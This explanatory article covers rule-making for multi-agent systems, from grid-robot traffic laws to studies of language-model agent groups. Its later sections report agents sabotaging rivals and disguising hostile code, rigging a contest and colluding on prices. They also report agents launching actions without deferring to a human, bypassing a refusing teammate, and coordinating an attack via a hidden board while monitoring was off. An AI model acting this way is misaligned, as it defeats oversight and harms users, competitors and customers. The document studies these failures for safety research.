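# Regulating systems of autonomous agents: how rules can make collective behaviour predictable and leave agents free to act

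## What is a regulated system of autonomous agents?

A regulated system of autonomous agents is a group of programs or robots that choose their own actions in a shared environment, together with the rules that govern those actions. Such a system can consist of robots in a warehouse, bidding programs in an online auction, or agents built on language models (the technology behind chatbots) that write marketing posts for competing firms. Each agent works towards its own goal, while whoever runs the system wants the group as a whole to avoid collisions, keep the auction honest, or write posts that do not deceive. *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems* (Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen, 2006) treats this as a version of an old problem in sociology, the link between what individuals do and what happens to their society. It asks how a system can work efficiently and still respect its members'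 autonomy.

### The warehouse

An *agent* is a program or robot that perceives its surroundings and chooses its own actions to pursue a goal. A *multi-agent system* consists of several agents whose actions affect one another in a shared environment. The environment also contains things without goals, which *Governance of Autonomous Agents on the Web* (Kampik, Mansour and colleagues, 2022) calls artefacts. In a warehouse, for example, the robots are agents, and the shelves and charging points are artefacts.

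The warehouse example comes from *On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995). Robots move on a square grid whose rows and columns stand for the paths between shelves. At each step, a robot moves to a neighbouring point or stays where it is. Two robots collide if they occupy the same point. The robots receive destinations at random times, and each must reach its own using as little time or energy as it can. Planning is trivial for a robot alone on the grid with one destination, but other robots can make a perfect plan worthless, because paths cross, queues form at bottlenecks, and one robot carries off the object that another was coming to fetch.

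Now suppose that different people program the robots. Shoham and Tennenholtz were thinking of the Gofer project at Stanford, which aimed to put about 100 mobile robots in a new building. Members of the department would program the robots individually, much as they did their workstations. In a commercial version, several firms might rent space in one warehouse, and each would send in and withdraw its own robots as trade required.

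Such a warehouse is an *open system*. Agents built by different people can join or leave it, and the operator cannot inspect their inner workings. Artikis, Sergot and Pitt, in *Specifying Norm-Governed Computational Societies*, give three marks of openness: the members' internal architecture is not public, the members need not share a measure of success, and nobody can predict their behaviour and interactions. This unpredictability makes rules worthwhile. Because the operator cannot read a robot's code, the rules can only be about behaviour the operator can observe.

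Shoham and Tennenholtz reject two obvious ways to run a space shared by robots, at least as general answers. The first is to have a single programmer write every robot's program and foresee every interaction among the robots. But one person is unlikely to control all the robots, and the rest would need reprogramming whenever a robot arrived or left. Even a programmer with full control would have no guidance on how to do the job.

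The opposite course is to let everyone program freely and settle each conflict as it arises. Two robots on a collision course could appeal to a central traffic controller, or they could negotiate and each move slightly to its right. Shoham and Tennenholtz don't object to either method in itself, but they worry about the number of conflicts. Among 100 robots, 4,950 pairs might get in each other's way, so appeals may overwhelm the controller, or the robots may have to negotiate at every step. Faster communication has presumably weakened this objection since 1995, but it doesn't solve the single programmer's problem, which is that the robots belong to other people.

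Rules like those for road traffic fall between the two. If every robot keeps to the right of the path, no two of them meet head-on, and nobody has to arbitrate or negotiate. Shoham and Tennenholtz call this a *social law*, a set of restrictions on agents' actions that the designer fixes before the system runs. The two rejected answers are the extremes. The single programmer in effect imposes a law that dictates every move, and the free-for-all has an empty law. Regulation covers the laws in between, including traffic laws under which robots provably never collide and still plan most of their own routes.

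### Norms, and what stands behind them

The *regulator* is whoever sets or applies the rules, which may be a designer, a program, a public authority or the agents themselves. The *system objective* is a property the whole system should have, such as freedom from collisions. A *norm* is a rule stating what agents must, may or must not do in given conditions, for example that an empty robot must give way to a loaded one. In *Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, a collection edited by Andrighetto, Governatori and colleagues (2013), Tina Balke and her co-authors distinguish norms from habits, which even a robot alone in a building may form, because norms exist only where there are others to deal with.

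A regulator can put a norm into effect by *regimentation*, which means building the system so that agents cannot break the norm. For example, a gate that opens in only one direction regiments a one-way lane. The alternative is *enforcement*, where agents can break the norm but the system detects violations and responds to them, usually with a *sanction* such as a fine or a suspension. The *monitor* is the part of the system that decides, from what it can observe, whether an agent broke the norm. In the warehouse, this might be a camera over the lane.

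Noriega, Chopra and colleagues (2013), in *Regulated MAS*, trace the distinction in this field to Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot. They add that a constraint no agent can violate seems more like a law of physics than a norm. Taken strictly, that would exclude regimentation from the subject. Most writers are less strict. Yan, Nardin and colleagues, in *A Unified View on Regulation Management in Multi-Agent Systems*, list both regimenting and enforcing as things a regulator can do.

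A regulator cannot always choose to make breaking a rule impossible. Noriega and colleagues give the example of a bank, whose software can prevent a customer from overdrawing an account but cannot stop them from writing a cheque for more than the account holds. Similarly, the warehouse operator fully controls the lock on a storage cage but cannot control which side of the path somebody else's robot drives on.

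Systems of language-model agents have the same parts, implemented differently. In the simulations in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026), the norms are plain sentences in each agent's instructions, such as a ban on toxic posts. The agents themselves can report violations, and the sanction is removal, after which an agent earns nothing for the rest of the run.

### Three meanings of autonomy

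Most definitions of an agent include autonomy, but Carabelea, Boissier and Florea (2004), in *Autonomy in Multi-agent Systems*, found no commonly agreed definition of it. This matters for regulation because people who disagree about whether rules destroy autonomy may mean different things by the word. At least three of these meanings need separate names.

*Room for choice* is the range of strategies that the rules leave open to an agent. Sometimes these strategies can be counted. A robot that has to travel four points east and three points north has 35 shortest routes to choose from, but only one if a rule requires robots to finish all east–west movement before they turn. Goodrich, Adams and Scheutz, in *Autonomy Reconsidered*, use a similar idea when they treat an agent's autonomy as the set of algorithms it can perform. That set depends on the agent's physical and computational powers,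 whereas room for choice also depends on what the regulator permits. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (1998), in *Minimal Social Laws*, look for a minimal law, which constrains agents as little as possible while still letting them achieve their goals, so that a robot whose abilities or tasks change can pick a new behaviour without interfering with the others.

*Norm autonomy* is an agent's ability to decide for itself whether to obey a norm. Picture a robot with an urgent delivery at the wrong end of a one-way lane. If it can compare the fine with the minutes saved, and drive in against the arrow when the delivery is worth it, it has norm autonomy. A robot whose programmer hard-coded the direction of travel has none. Boella and colleagues make this ability part of their definition of a *normative multi-agent system*, in which agents can decide whether to follow norms that the system represents explicitly.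 (They also use "norm autonomous" more broadly, for agents whose norms emerge among themselves.)

Kampik and colleagues distinguish agents by what they can do with a norm. Norm-unaware agents cannot reason about it, so something outside them has to ensure that they comply. Norm-aware agents weigh it against their goals, the penalty and the likelihood of enforcement. Value-aware agents can also help make and revise norms. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) sets a similar standard for agents built on models that handle both text and images. They should identify the relevant norms, detect violations, and make an informed decision about whether to comply, which a robot that can only obey cannot do.

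*Independence from supervision* is the everyday meaning of autonomy: acting without a human approving each step. *Towards a Taxonomy of Autonomous Systems* emphasises this sense, focusing on how far the user's involvement in running the system diminishes. Kampik and colleagues describe three arrangements. With a human *in the loop*, a person may intervene in every decision, as when a dispatcher approves each route before the robot sets off. A human *on the loop* takes part in the design and monitors the operation, as when a night manager watches a screen. A human *in command* oversees the whole system and decides when and how to use it.

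*Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025) argues that central oversight, static rules and periodic audits become less effective once language-model agents negotiate and coordinate without constant supervision, because these tools assume a stable, observable system. This suggests a greater need for rules that operate while the agents are running, though the claim rests on argument rather than measurement.

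A rule can remove autonomy in one of these senses and leave it intact in another. The simplest traffic law that Shoham and Tennenholtz consider makes every robot follow one fixed, winding path around the entire grid. A robot under this law has no choice about movement, but it could follow the path for years without a human approving anything. If a dispatcher must instead approve each trip, and approves any safe route, the robot can still choose among all 35 routes but is no longer independent of supervision. Norm autonomy can also be lost on its own, as the one-way lane shows. The permitted routes, and so the room for choice, are the same whether the operator paints an arrow on the floor or installs a gate, but only the gate takes away the robot's decision about whether to comply.

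### Two meanings of predictability

The strong kind of predictability is a *guarantee*, which is a property that holds in every course of events the rules permit. If all robots keep to the right, there will be no head-on collisions, wherever the robots are going and however the different firms programmed them. The operator can know this without knowing any robot's plan, which makes guarantees attractive in an open system.

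Shoham and Tennenholtz guarantee freedom from collisions only if all programmers abide by the law, so a single robot driving on the left voids the guarantee. Tennenholtz (1998) later identified this assumption as a gap in the theory. Where each agent has a different designer, some laws may be irrational from an agent's own point of view, and whoever designs the laws can no longer assume that agents will obey them. A guarantee is therefore hard to reconcile with norm autonomy unless the agents have their own reasons to comply. The guarantee is also narrow, since the keep-right rule covers head-on collisions but does not guarantee delivery times.

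*Statistical predictability* is a weaker property, meaning that outcomes vary little from run to run. Suppose that over 1,000 night shifts the operator logged close to 1,200 deliveries on nearly every shift, and damaged goods on two. The operator can rely on this record to plan staffing and buy insurance, but can't promise that nothing will break tonight.

Experiments with language-model agents provide this second sort of evidence. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) simulated markets in which such agents ran competing firms, with 90 runs under each set of rules. Severe collusion occurred in 50% of the runs without governance and in 5.6% (5 of 90) of those with monitored rules and sanctions. The variance of an outcome that either happens or does not, with frequency *p*, is *p*(1 − *p*). This is 0.25 at 50%, the highest possible value, and about 0.05 at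 5.6%. The governed markets were therefore more predictable as well as less collusive.

A system can be predictable without meeting its objective. If the agents in a market colluded in all 90 runs, the market would be perfectly predictable and bad for every customer, so predictability is worth pursuing only when the predictable outcome is the system objective.

### From social laws to language-model agents

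Yoram Moses, Tennenholtz and Shoham began studying social laws in the early 1990s, focusing on restrictions that a designer works out in advance for agents that obey them. Around 2000, researchers turned to agents that might disobey. Naftaly Minsky and Victoria Ungureanu proposed law-governed interaction, in which decentralised mechanisms enforce explicit policies. Marc Esteva and colleagues developed *electronic institutions*, software that admits agents to defined roles, restricts which messages they may exchange, and applies sanctions, without inspecting their internal workings. Researchers working on normative multi-agent systems, in which norms are represented explicitly and agents can reason about them and break them, held their own symposium in 2005 and seminars at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany in 2007, 2009 and 2012.

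Language models have changed how rules for agents are written. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes a move from rigid, logic-based norms, which aimed at mathematically verifiable systems, to principles in ordinary language that an agent interprets for itself. Researchers still use the older vocabulary. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026), a research agenda for agents that help to run buildings, treats the choice between regimentation and enforcement as a basic architectural decision, and Yan and colleagues still describe balancing agents' autonomy with control of the system as a challenge after more than forty years of work on multi-agent systems. Researchers can now more easily test how rules affect agents that read and reason in ordinary language. *Artificial Institutions* (2026) kept the agents and their payoffs fixed, varied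 only the institutional rules, and found that outcomes shifted by about as much as they do between very different families of language models.

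## Does making a group predictable always cost its members freedom?

It can seem obvious that a regulator must pay for predictability with the agents' freedom. The argument goes like this:

1. The more options each agent has, the more joint outcomes the group can produce.
2. The more joint outcomes the group can produce, the harder it is to foresee which one will occur.
3. A regulator who wants a predictable group must therefore leave its agents fewer options.

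Freedom here means room for choice. In *Social Order and Adaptability in Animal and Human Cultures*, Feltovich, Bradshaw and colleagues treat mutual predictability as the basis of social order, among animals as well as people, and infer that the more autonomous agents are, the more regulation they need. But the policies they propose set outer bounds on an agent's behaviour and leave it "otherwise free to act", so that it can adapt to problems nobody foresaw.

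### Counting outcomes and foreseeing them

Giving each agent more options does increase the number of possible outcomes for the group. If each of *n* agents has *k* options, the group has *kⁿ* joint actions. A robot on the warehouse grid has up to five moves per step, including staying put, so two robots have up to 25 joint moves and 100 robots have up to 5¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁶⁹. But the operator cares about joint moves only as far as they affect the system objective. If a robot can take either the left or the right aisle without causing a collision, the operator can treat the two outcomes as one.

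Having more possible outcomes may not make a group harder to predict, because a guarantee doesn't require the operator to foresee which outcome will occur. For example, a law that prevents collisions does so whether it leaves the agents ten joint moves or 10⁶⁰.

Statistical predictability depends on how evenly probability spreads over the outcomes. The standard measure is Shannon entropy, *H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*, where *pᵢ* is the probability of outcome *i*. A robot that picks evenly between two routes has an entropy of 1 bit. Another robot has eight routes but takes the same one 99% of the time and divides the remaining 1% equally among the other seven. Its entropy is about 0.11 bits, so it is much easier to predict despite having four times as many options.

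Taking away agents' options doesn't guarantee that the group will be predictable. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) describes a group in which no agent has any choice. Each agent holds one symbol, exchanges copies with its neighbours, and looks up its next symbol in a small fixed table. An inspector could fully check any one agent in a short, fixed time. But together the agents carry out a long computation, and deciding whether the group will ever take a forbidden action is *PSPACE-complete*. This means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory that grows moderately with the problem's size, and no known method solves all such problems quickly. Franco and Gershenson built this group to be difficult, so the result doesn't imply that ordinary groups of simple agents are hard to predict.

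So the number of options matters less than which ones a rule removes. If the operator forbids the warehouse robots to stand still, every robot loses a move and collisions become harder to avoid. Other rules help a good deal while removing almost no options. Feltovich and colleagues wrote policies for the Personal Satellite Assistant, a softball-sized flying robot that NASA was developing to help astronauts. One policy requires the robot to signal for a few seconds before it moves more than a set distance. The robot can still go wherever it could before, only slightly later, and the astronauts have time to get out of its way.

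### Two robots in a corridor

A rule that removes one of an agent's options can even benefit that agent. Suppose two robots, A and B, drive towards each other along a corridor wide enough for both. Each must swerve to its own left or right, and neither can see the other's choice in time to react. They pass safely if both go left or both go right, and block each other otherwise.

| | B goes left | B goes right |
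|---|---|---|
| **A goes left** | They pass | They block each other |
| **A goes right** | They block each other | They pass |

Without a rule, neither robot has a move that guarantees it can pass, because the other may block it whether it goes left or right. If both choose at random, they pass half the time, so a robot that meets ten others on its way has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting past them all at the first attempt.

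Now the operator introduces the rule "keep right". Each robot loses one of its two options, and only one of the four joint outcomes remains, in which the robots are guaranteed to pass each other. The lost option was worth little, since going left let a robot pass only if the other happened to go left too.

Whether the robots are less free now depends on what one counts. Each has fewer moves, but it can now guarantee that it gets through, which it couldn't do before. The gain is larger over a whole journey. The rule governs only which side of a path a robot uses, so a robot with 35 shortest routes to its destination keeps all 35, and a head-on meeting can no longer stop it on any of them.

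This counterexample refutes the claim that predictability *always* reduces freedom, but it depends on the robots' interests coinciding. Both need to pass, and either side would suit them. If A had a fragile load sticking out on one side, keeping right might be worse for it, and if both robots needed the last free charging point, no rule could satisfy both. Some laws, like the single winding path around the grid, are also far more restrictive than necessary, so researchers look for minimal social laws.

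Both robots also have to follow the same rule. "Keep left" would work just as well, but a robot that keeps left will always block one that keeps right. Feltovich and colleagues quote a real case from the design writer Donald Norman. When two cars approach a narrow bridge from opposite ends, a driver in Mexico flashes the headlights to claim the right of way, while a driver in Britain flashes them to give it up. Each rule is predictable to drivers from the same country, but if a Mexican driver flashes at a British one, both may drive onto the bridge, and if the British driver flashes first, both may wait.

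### Predictable agents in badly behaved groups

Agents with identical habits can also cause trouble. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments with groups of agents built on Claude, the company's family of language models. Anthropic calls individual agents "low variance" because agents with the same model and similar context tend to do the same thing where people's choices would vary widely.

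In one experiment, 30 agents began work on a computer game at the same moment, and 18 of them gave their *branch* (a separate line of work in the shared code) the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In several runs of a fiction workshop, where the agents had no guidance on what to write about, several called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked a group to each build something impressive, over half chose either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself. These agents could talk to one another, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

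These agents had an almost unlimited choice of names, titles and projects, yet an observer could have guessed much of what they did. This is further evidence against the idea that more options mean less predictability. Such similar behaviour is also a danger to the group. Suppose that each of 100 agents has a 1% chance of making a certain mistake on any given day. If they err independently, the group makes one mistake a day on average, with a standard deviation of about 1, and the operator can plan for that. If they are perfect copies in the same situation, all 100 err together on about one day in 100, and none err on the other days. The average is still one mistake a day, but the standard deviation is about 10, so the group is much less predictable even though each agent is as reliable as before.

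Real agents fall between these extremes. If *p* is each agent's chance of a mistake and ρ is the correlation between any two agents' mistakes, the variance of the total number of mistakes among *n* agents is *np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]. With 100 agents, a correlation of 0.05 makes the variance about six times as large as it would be if mistakes were independent. Anthropic saw agents fail together in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate. Although the agents could communicate, they settled on the same strategy and all defected at once, which reduced their total reward.

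The job queue collapsed for a similar reason. Anthropic asked agents to manage job queues for a system with limited bandwidth. With no other means of coordinating, the agents set up background programs that polled the system 30 times a second to get their jobs through. In one run the system received 2.4 million job requests and accepted 117. The tactic makes sense for a single agent, since whoever asks most often is most likely to get a free place, but when every agent uses it, none gains an advantage and the requests swamp the system.

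A limit of one request a minute, for example, would stop every agent from sending requests more often, but doing so helps an agent only if the others can't do the same. As in the corridor, all of them could be better off under the rule. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents can agree on protocols, and adds that its success would depend on the agents' prompts and motivations and on how readily the underlying model collaborates.

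In the pricing game, the group was too predictable. Three to eight agents played sellers in a *Bertrand game*, in which firms compete by setting prices. In the textbook version, firms with identical goods and costs undercut one another until the price falls to cost. Anthropic's sellers all paid the same wholesale price, and each sought to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, they still matched one another's prices to the penny using a public listings board.

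Closing the channel reduced the agents' options without restoring competition. The price listings were enough to sustain collusion, because a seller who cuts its price wins extra customers only until the others see the new price and match it. They then all share the same customers at a lower margin. A regulator who wants competitive prices needs a different rule, possibly one with sanctions for collusion. That rule would cost the sellers their profits from collusion, which would go to their customers.

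Conflict was most severe when the agents could not all reach their goals. Anthropic gave three copies of the same model the same Python server program and told each to convert it to a different language. At first none of them knew about the others. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes per model. With every model, the agents quickly began to treat one another as deliberately obstructive and to sabotage each other. They disabled each other's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly killed rival processes, and disguised hostile code as another agent's work.

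How the conflict ended depended on the model. With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce that all three agents accepted. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most episodes either ended by force, typically when one agent locked the others out, or never ended. Dozens were unresolved after four hours. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled within two hours. But the Mythos models often locked their rivals out before making peace, so more capable models were not simply more peaceful.

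No rule could have let all three agents succeed, because only one version could end up running the server. At best, a rule could decide which agents had to give way and prevent the sabotage. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents devised such a rule themselves, a contest to find which version performed best. The agent working in Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but still favour Rust. It won, and the losers gave up the task their instructions had set them. The trade-off between predictability and freedom is real in this case, because an orderly outcome required two agents to abandon their goals.

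In an Anthropic experiment, tighter organisation made little difference to how well agents with a shared goal performed. Groups of 10 to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game for the web. The baseline prompt told them to form teams and work together. A second prompt specified the teams, such as core programming, artistic direction and play-testing, and a third made one agent the "CEO" and told the rest to take assignments from it. The games were bad under all three prompts.

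The model mattered more. In groups of 80, agents built on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 submitted 876 and 980 sets of changes to the shared code, but most were never merged. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of their changes, largely by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and merged their work. Newer models have since managed much larger projects. According to Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, by November 2026 Fable 5.2 had coordinated more than 1,000 agents over eight days to build a working prototype of an operating system. Both the task and the model were different, so this doesn't show whether better central direction would have saved the games.

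All of these settings are artificial, which limits what can be inferred about deployed agents. The groups consisted mostly of copies of one model with similar instructions. Anthropic expects deployed agents to vary more, because they will have different contexts and makers, but still to behave more alike than people would. The figure of 2.4 million requests comes from a single run, which shows that a queue can collapse in this way but not how often one will. The 98% describes how Mythos 5 agents treat copies of themselves, and they might treat another company's agents quite differently. Anthropic designed the migration task after seeing something similar in real use, but it built a conflict into every episode, so the results can't be used to estimate how often real users set their agents incompatible tasks.

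### Why safe agents can make an unsafe group

Testing agents separately can show that a group of them is safe only if safety is *compositional*, meaning that a group is safe whenever each member is safe alone. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, argues that many safety properties are not compositional. A group may lack a property that all its members have, such as willingness to accept correction, or acquire a dangerous ability that none of them has. De Domenico (2026), in *Agentic AI needs a science of interaction*, expects that understanding how agents interact will matter as much as improving each one.

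Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, gives the smallest possible example, in which two harmless capabilities give access to a forbidden one only when combined. For instance, one agent might be able to read a firm's customer records but not send anything out, while another can email outsiders but not see the records. Together they can leak the records, though neither could do so alone. This problem cannot arise where every capability depends on just one other, because one of the agents could already reach alone anything the pair can reach. But joint requirements are common. Spera found them in 42.6% of a sample of recorded tasks involving several tools, although that figure includes all joint requirements, not just dangerous ones.

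Franco and Gershenson prove that no list of individually approved agents, however strict the test, can pick out exactly the safe pairs. Suppose sender 1 transmits the number 1, sender 2 transmits the number 2, and receivers 1 and 2 each do something forbidden only when they receive their own number. Sender 1 is safe with receiver 2, and sender 2 is safe with receiver 1, so all four agents belong on the list. But the list then also approves the unsafe pair of sender 1 and receiver 1. The regulator could remove both receivers, but that would ban the safe pairs too, so judging agents individually would restrict their freedom more than judging them in pairs.

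Human oversight can break down in the same way. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, ask whether agents that would each defer to a human when acting alone will still defer when acting together. In their example, two agents each control an advertising campaign and can launch it, scrap it, or wait for the marketing manager to decide. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 on average and the other's −0.48, with considerable uncertainty. The manager knows the true values but sometimes makes the wrong choice. If both campaigns run, the result is a weighted average of their values, with a weight of 40% on the first and 60% on the second.

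If the second agent scraps its campaign, the first expects 0.49 from waiting and 0.48 from launching, so it waits. If the second agent launches, the first expects −0.18 from waiting and −0.10 from launching, so it launches too. The second agent reasons the same way, expecting 0.03 from waiting and 0.10 from launching when the first launches. The only stable outcome in which neither agent randomises is for both to launch without asking. An agent that waited would let the manager run only the other agent's campaign, which the waiting agent expects to lose money.

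The preference for waiting is only 0.01, but Agrawal and colleagues report the same failure for many other ways of combining the two values. Deference does carry over to the group if the values are added together, because the other agent's decision then doesn't affect whether waiting is worthwhile. The model also assumes that the agents decide simultaneously and without communicating, and Agrawal and colleagues note that relaxing either assumption could reduce or worsen the failure.

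In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams built on the same language models across 12 business tasks. Two tasks involved software, and ten involved writing consultancy proposals for situations based on US federal enforcement actions against companies. The teams did better on business goals but worse on ethics, which for the proposals meant adherence to principles published by the model's developer. With Opus 4.1, the single agent scored 2.92 points higher than the team on ethics, on a scale from 1 to 7, and 2.27 points higher when the researchers excluded refusals.

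Part of the explanation is that when one agent in a team refused, the others stopped emailing it and carried on without it. Agents with a narrow part of the task also overlooked the ethical constraints on the whole. Shen and colleagues chose tasks in which profit conflicted with ethics, and they claim only that realistic cases of this kind exist, not that every model or team behaves this way.

Some evidence also comes from outside the laboratory. Anderson describes a hacking group that used Claude to split an espionage campaign into harmless-looking subtasks, which other Claude agents then carried out. In another case, OpenAI's agents used a hidden message board during a security evaluation to coordinate a real attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and some reasoned that they should continue because their peers were doing it. It is unclear how much the group changed its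 members in this second case. OpenAI had deliberately disabled its monitoring for the evaluation, and Anderson thinks that agents would probably have found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat.

In August 2026 Anderson could find few tests of groups in the reports that developers publish with new models. Such tests are possible in principle. In Spera's model, a group is unsafe exactly when its members' pooled capabilities include one of a fixed set of minimal unsafe combinations. Working out that set can be very hard, but a regulator who has it can quickly check whether a new agent may join. The regulator can also break up any such combination by removing one capability. For example, stopping the second agent from emailing outsiders is enough to prevent the leak of customer records, and the first agent can still read the records.

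## How few restrictions are enough to guarantee an objective?

Shoham and Tennenholtz looked for restrictions that would make their warehouse grid safe without hindering the robots much. They found several traffic laws that rule out collisions. Under one, a robot may travel thousands of steps to reach a neighbouring point, while others delay it only by a modest factor.

### Traffic laws for the grid

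The grid has *n* rows and *n* columns, with *m* robots driving on it. A move to a neighbouring point takes one unit of time and one unit of energy, or *c* units of each (*c* > 1) if the robot starts from rest. Standing still takes time but no energy. A law has to prevent collisions and still let the robots reach their destinations, which rules out a ban on all movement.

The winding path is the most rigid law. Every robot moves at every step, up the right-hand column and then back and forth across the rows until it reaches the bottom again. Because all the robots follow the same circuit at the same speed, the gaps between them never close, and they need no sensors. But the circuit passes through all *n*² points, so a trip can take up to *n*² − 1 steps. On a 100 by 100 grid, a robot takes 9,999 steps to return to the point it has just left.

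Robots that can sense others nearby have more options, but the obvious ones have problems. If the robots take turns to move, 10 robots that each travel 100 steps need 1,000 units of time, a parked robot can block the way, and the timetable has to change whenever a robot joins. If they give way to whoever comes from the right, four robots that reach a crossing together can wait for one another forever.

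Shoham and Tennenholtz's better law resembles a town plan, with one-way main roads around blocks of side streets. It assumes that each robot can detect others up to one point away, including diagonally, and that the number of robots grows no faster than √*n*. The law has eight parts:

1. A coarser grid of main roads divides the original grid into blocks of 2*m* by 2*m* points.
2. On odd-numbered main rows robots drive only right, and on even-numbered ones only left.
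3. On odd-numbered main columns they drive only down, and on even-numbered ones only up.
4. At a junction of main roads, the robot that came within one step of it first goes first. If two arrive together, the one on the column has priority.
5. A robot may switch between rows and columns only *k* times, where *k* is a small constant, before it leaves the main roads and enters a block.
6. Inside a block, every robot follows a prescribed pattern of waiting and driving.
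7. A robot may stop only if the robot in front has stopped or another part of the law requires it.
8. The points where robots leave a block count as junctions.

Shoham and Tennenholtz's results depend on the sixth part, which they admit looks strange. A robot enters the block at the lower left and drives along the lowest row. When it reaches the far end or finds another robot directly in front, it waits for 2*n* + *ckm* time units. It must then travel from the lower right corner to the opposite corner in exactly 4*m* − 2 steps, by any route that avoids the block's edges, before leaving by a fixed exit.

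Since 4*m* − 2 is the shortest distance between those corners, every step brings the robot closer to the far corner. A robot that set off earlier is therefore always closer to that corner than one that set off later, so the two can't be at the same point. The long wait gives other robots time to finish their trips, and the waiting robot can switch off its engine.

Shoham and Tennenholtz prove that no collisions occur under this law. They also prove that if a robot could reach its goal in *t* units of time and energy when alone, it has a plan that takes at most *t* + 2*n* + *o*(*n*) units of time in traffic, where *o*(*n*) stands for delays that become negligible relative to *n* as the grid grows. A trip of *n* steps therefore takes at most about three times as long as it would on an empty grid. The extra energy is negligible on long trips.

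Most of the delay comes from the wait inside the block. Without it, a trip takes about *ct* units of time, which is 50% longer than on an empty grid if *c* is 1.5. Shoham and Tennenholtz conclude that robots that accelerate quickly and cheaply may be worth more than a sophisticated communication system.

Their law for crowded grids, where the number of robots may be proportional to *n*, treats the whole grid as one large block. The robots start on the bottom row and drive to its right-hand end. From there, each can take any route to the upper left that goes only up or left, then returns along the top row and down the right-hand column. A robot can reach any goal within 4*n* steps, or 400 on the 100 by 100 grid.

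These robots need no sensors either, so a lack of sensors doesn't explain why the winding path is so slow. The designer could have given the same robots more choice of route and shorter trips with the same protection from collisions. Under the crowded-grid law, a robot with several destinations still has to go round again if it can't visit them all while moving up and left.

### Useful and minimal laws

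Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (2000), in *Choosing social laws for multi-agent systems*, give a general definition of what such laws must achieve. Suppose that agent 1 has a set of possible strategies *S*₁ and agent 2 a set *S*₂. A goal is a set of pairs of strategies, namely the pairs that bring it about. A social law forbids some of each agent's strategies and leaves the permitted sets *P*₁ and *P*₂. The law is *useful* if it meets three conditions:

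1. For every goal *g* that agent 1 may have, there is a strategy *s*₁ in *P*₁ such that (*s*₁, *s*₂) is in *g* for every *s*₂ in *P*₂.
2. The same holds for agent 2, with the roles exchanged.
3. For every safety goal *h*, such as the absence of collisions, (*s*₁, *s*₂) is in *h* for every *s*₁ in *P*₁ and every *s*₂ in *P*₂.

So each agent must have a strategy that works whatever the other lawfully does. The agent doesn't have to use that strategy, but the safety goals must hold whatever both agents lawfully choose. With more than two agents, the definition treats all the others as a single opponent.

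An extra prohibition never endangers a safety goal, because it only removes cases in which the goal could fail, but it can take away the strategy an agent needs for its own goal. For example, a law might allow robots to enter a junction only if the crossing road is free. This prevents collisions, but two robots that arrive together may both wait forever, so the law isn't useful. Letting them take turns crossing solves the problem. Moses and Tennenholtz called the search for a law that is strict enough but not too strict the *golden mean* problem.

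There are often several useful laws. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz call a useful law *minimal* if no other useful law forbids only part of what it forbids. "Keep right" in the corridor is minimal, since allowing either robot to go left would leave the other without a guaranteed way through. "Keep left" is minimal too, so there can be more than one minimal law. The definition compares two laws only when one forbids everything the other forbids, regardless of how many prohibitions each contains.

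### Vehicles on a ring

Fitoussi and Tennenholtz apply the definition to a ring-shaped assembly line with *n* stations. At each step, a vehicle can move one station clockwise or anticlockwise, or stay put. It can see whether the two stations on either side of it are free. Any station may be its destination. Two vehicles collide if they are at the same station.

The simplest useful law makes every vehicle move clockwise at every step. Nobody collides, and each vehicle reaches any station within *n* − 1 steps, but it has no choice about how to move. The alternative law depends on the stations behind the vehicle, meaning those on its anticlockwise side:

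| Station directly behind | Next station behind | What the vehicle may do |
|---|---|---|
| Occupied | Free or occupied | Move clockwise |
| Free | Occupied | Move clockwise or stay |
| Free | Free | Move clockwise, stay or move anticlockwise |

To see why this is safe, suppose vehicle X is behind vehicle Y. If X is directly behind, Y has to move clockwise, so X can take its place. If one free station separates them, Y can't reverse, so X can move into the gap. If two or more free stations separate them, the vehicles can even move towards each other without meeting. Moving clockwise is therefore always legal and safe, and every vehicle can still reach any station within *n* − 1 steps.

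The law is also minimal. If Y could stay put with X directly behind it, X could no longer safely move clockwise. The designer would have to forbid that move, so the new law would not be a relaxation of the old one.

How much freedom the vehicles gain depends on the traffic. On a ring of 12 stations, three evenly spaced vehicles have three legal moves each, so there are 27 safe joint moves, whereas the clockwise law allows one. If the vehicles are nose to tail, only the last has a choice, and there are three joint moves.

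A vehicle given a new job, such as stopping to load parts, can do it under the minimal law whenever no other vehicle is directly behind it. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz don't measure how much this flexibility helps. They accept that a designer who cares little about it may prefer a stricter law, because extra freedom can lead to more complex and less efficient behaviour.

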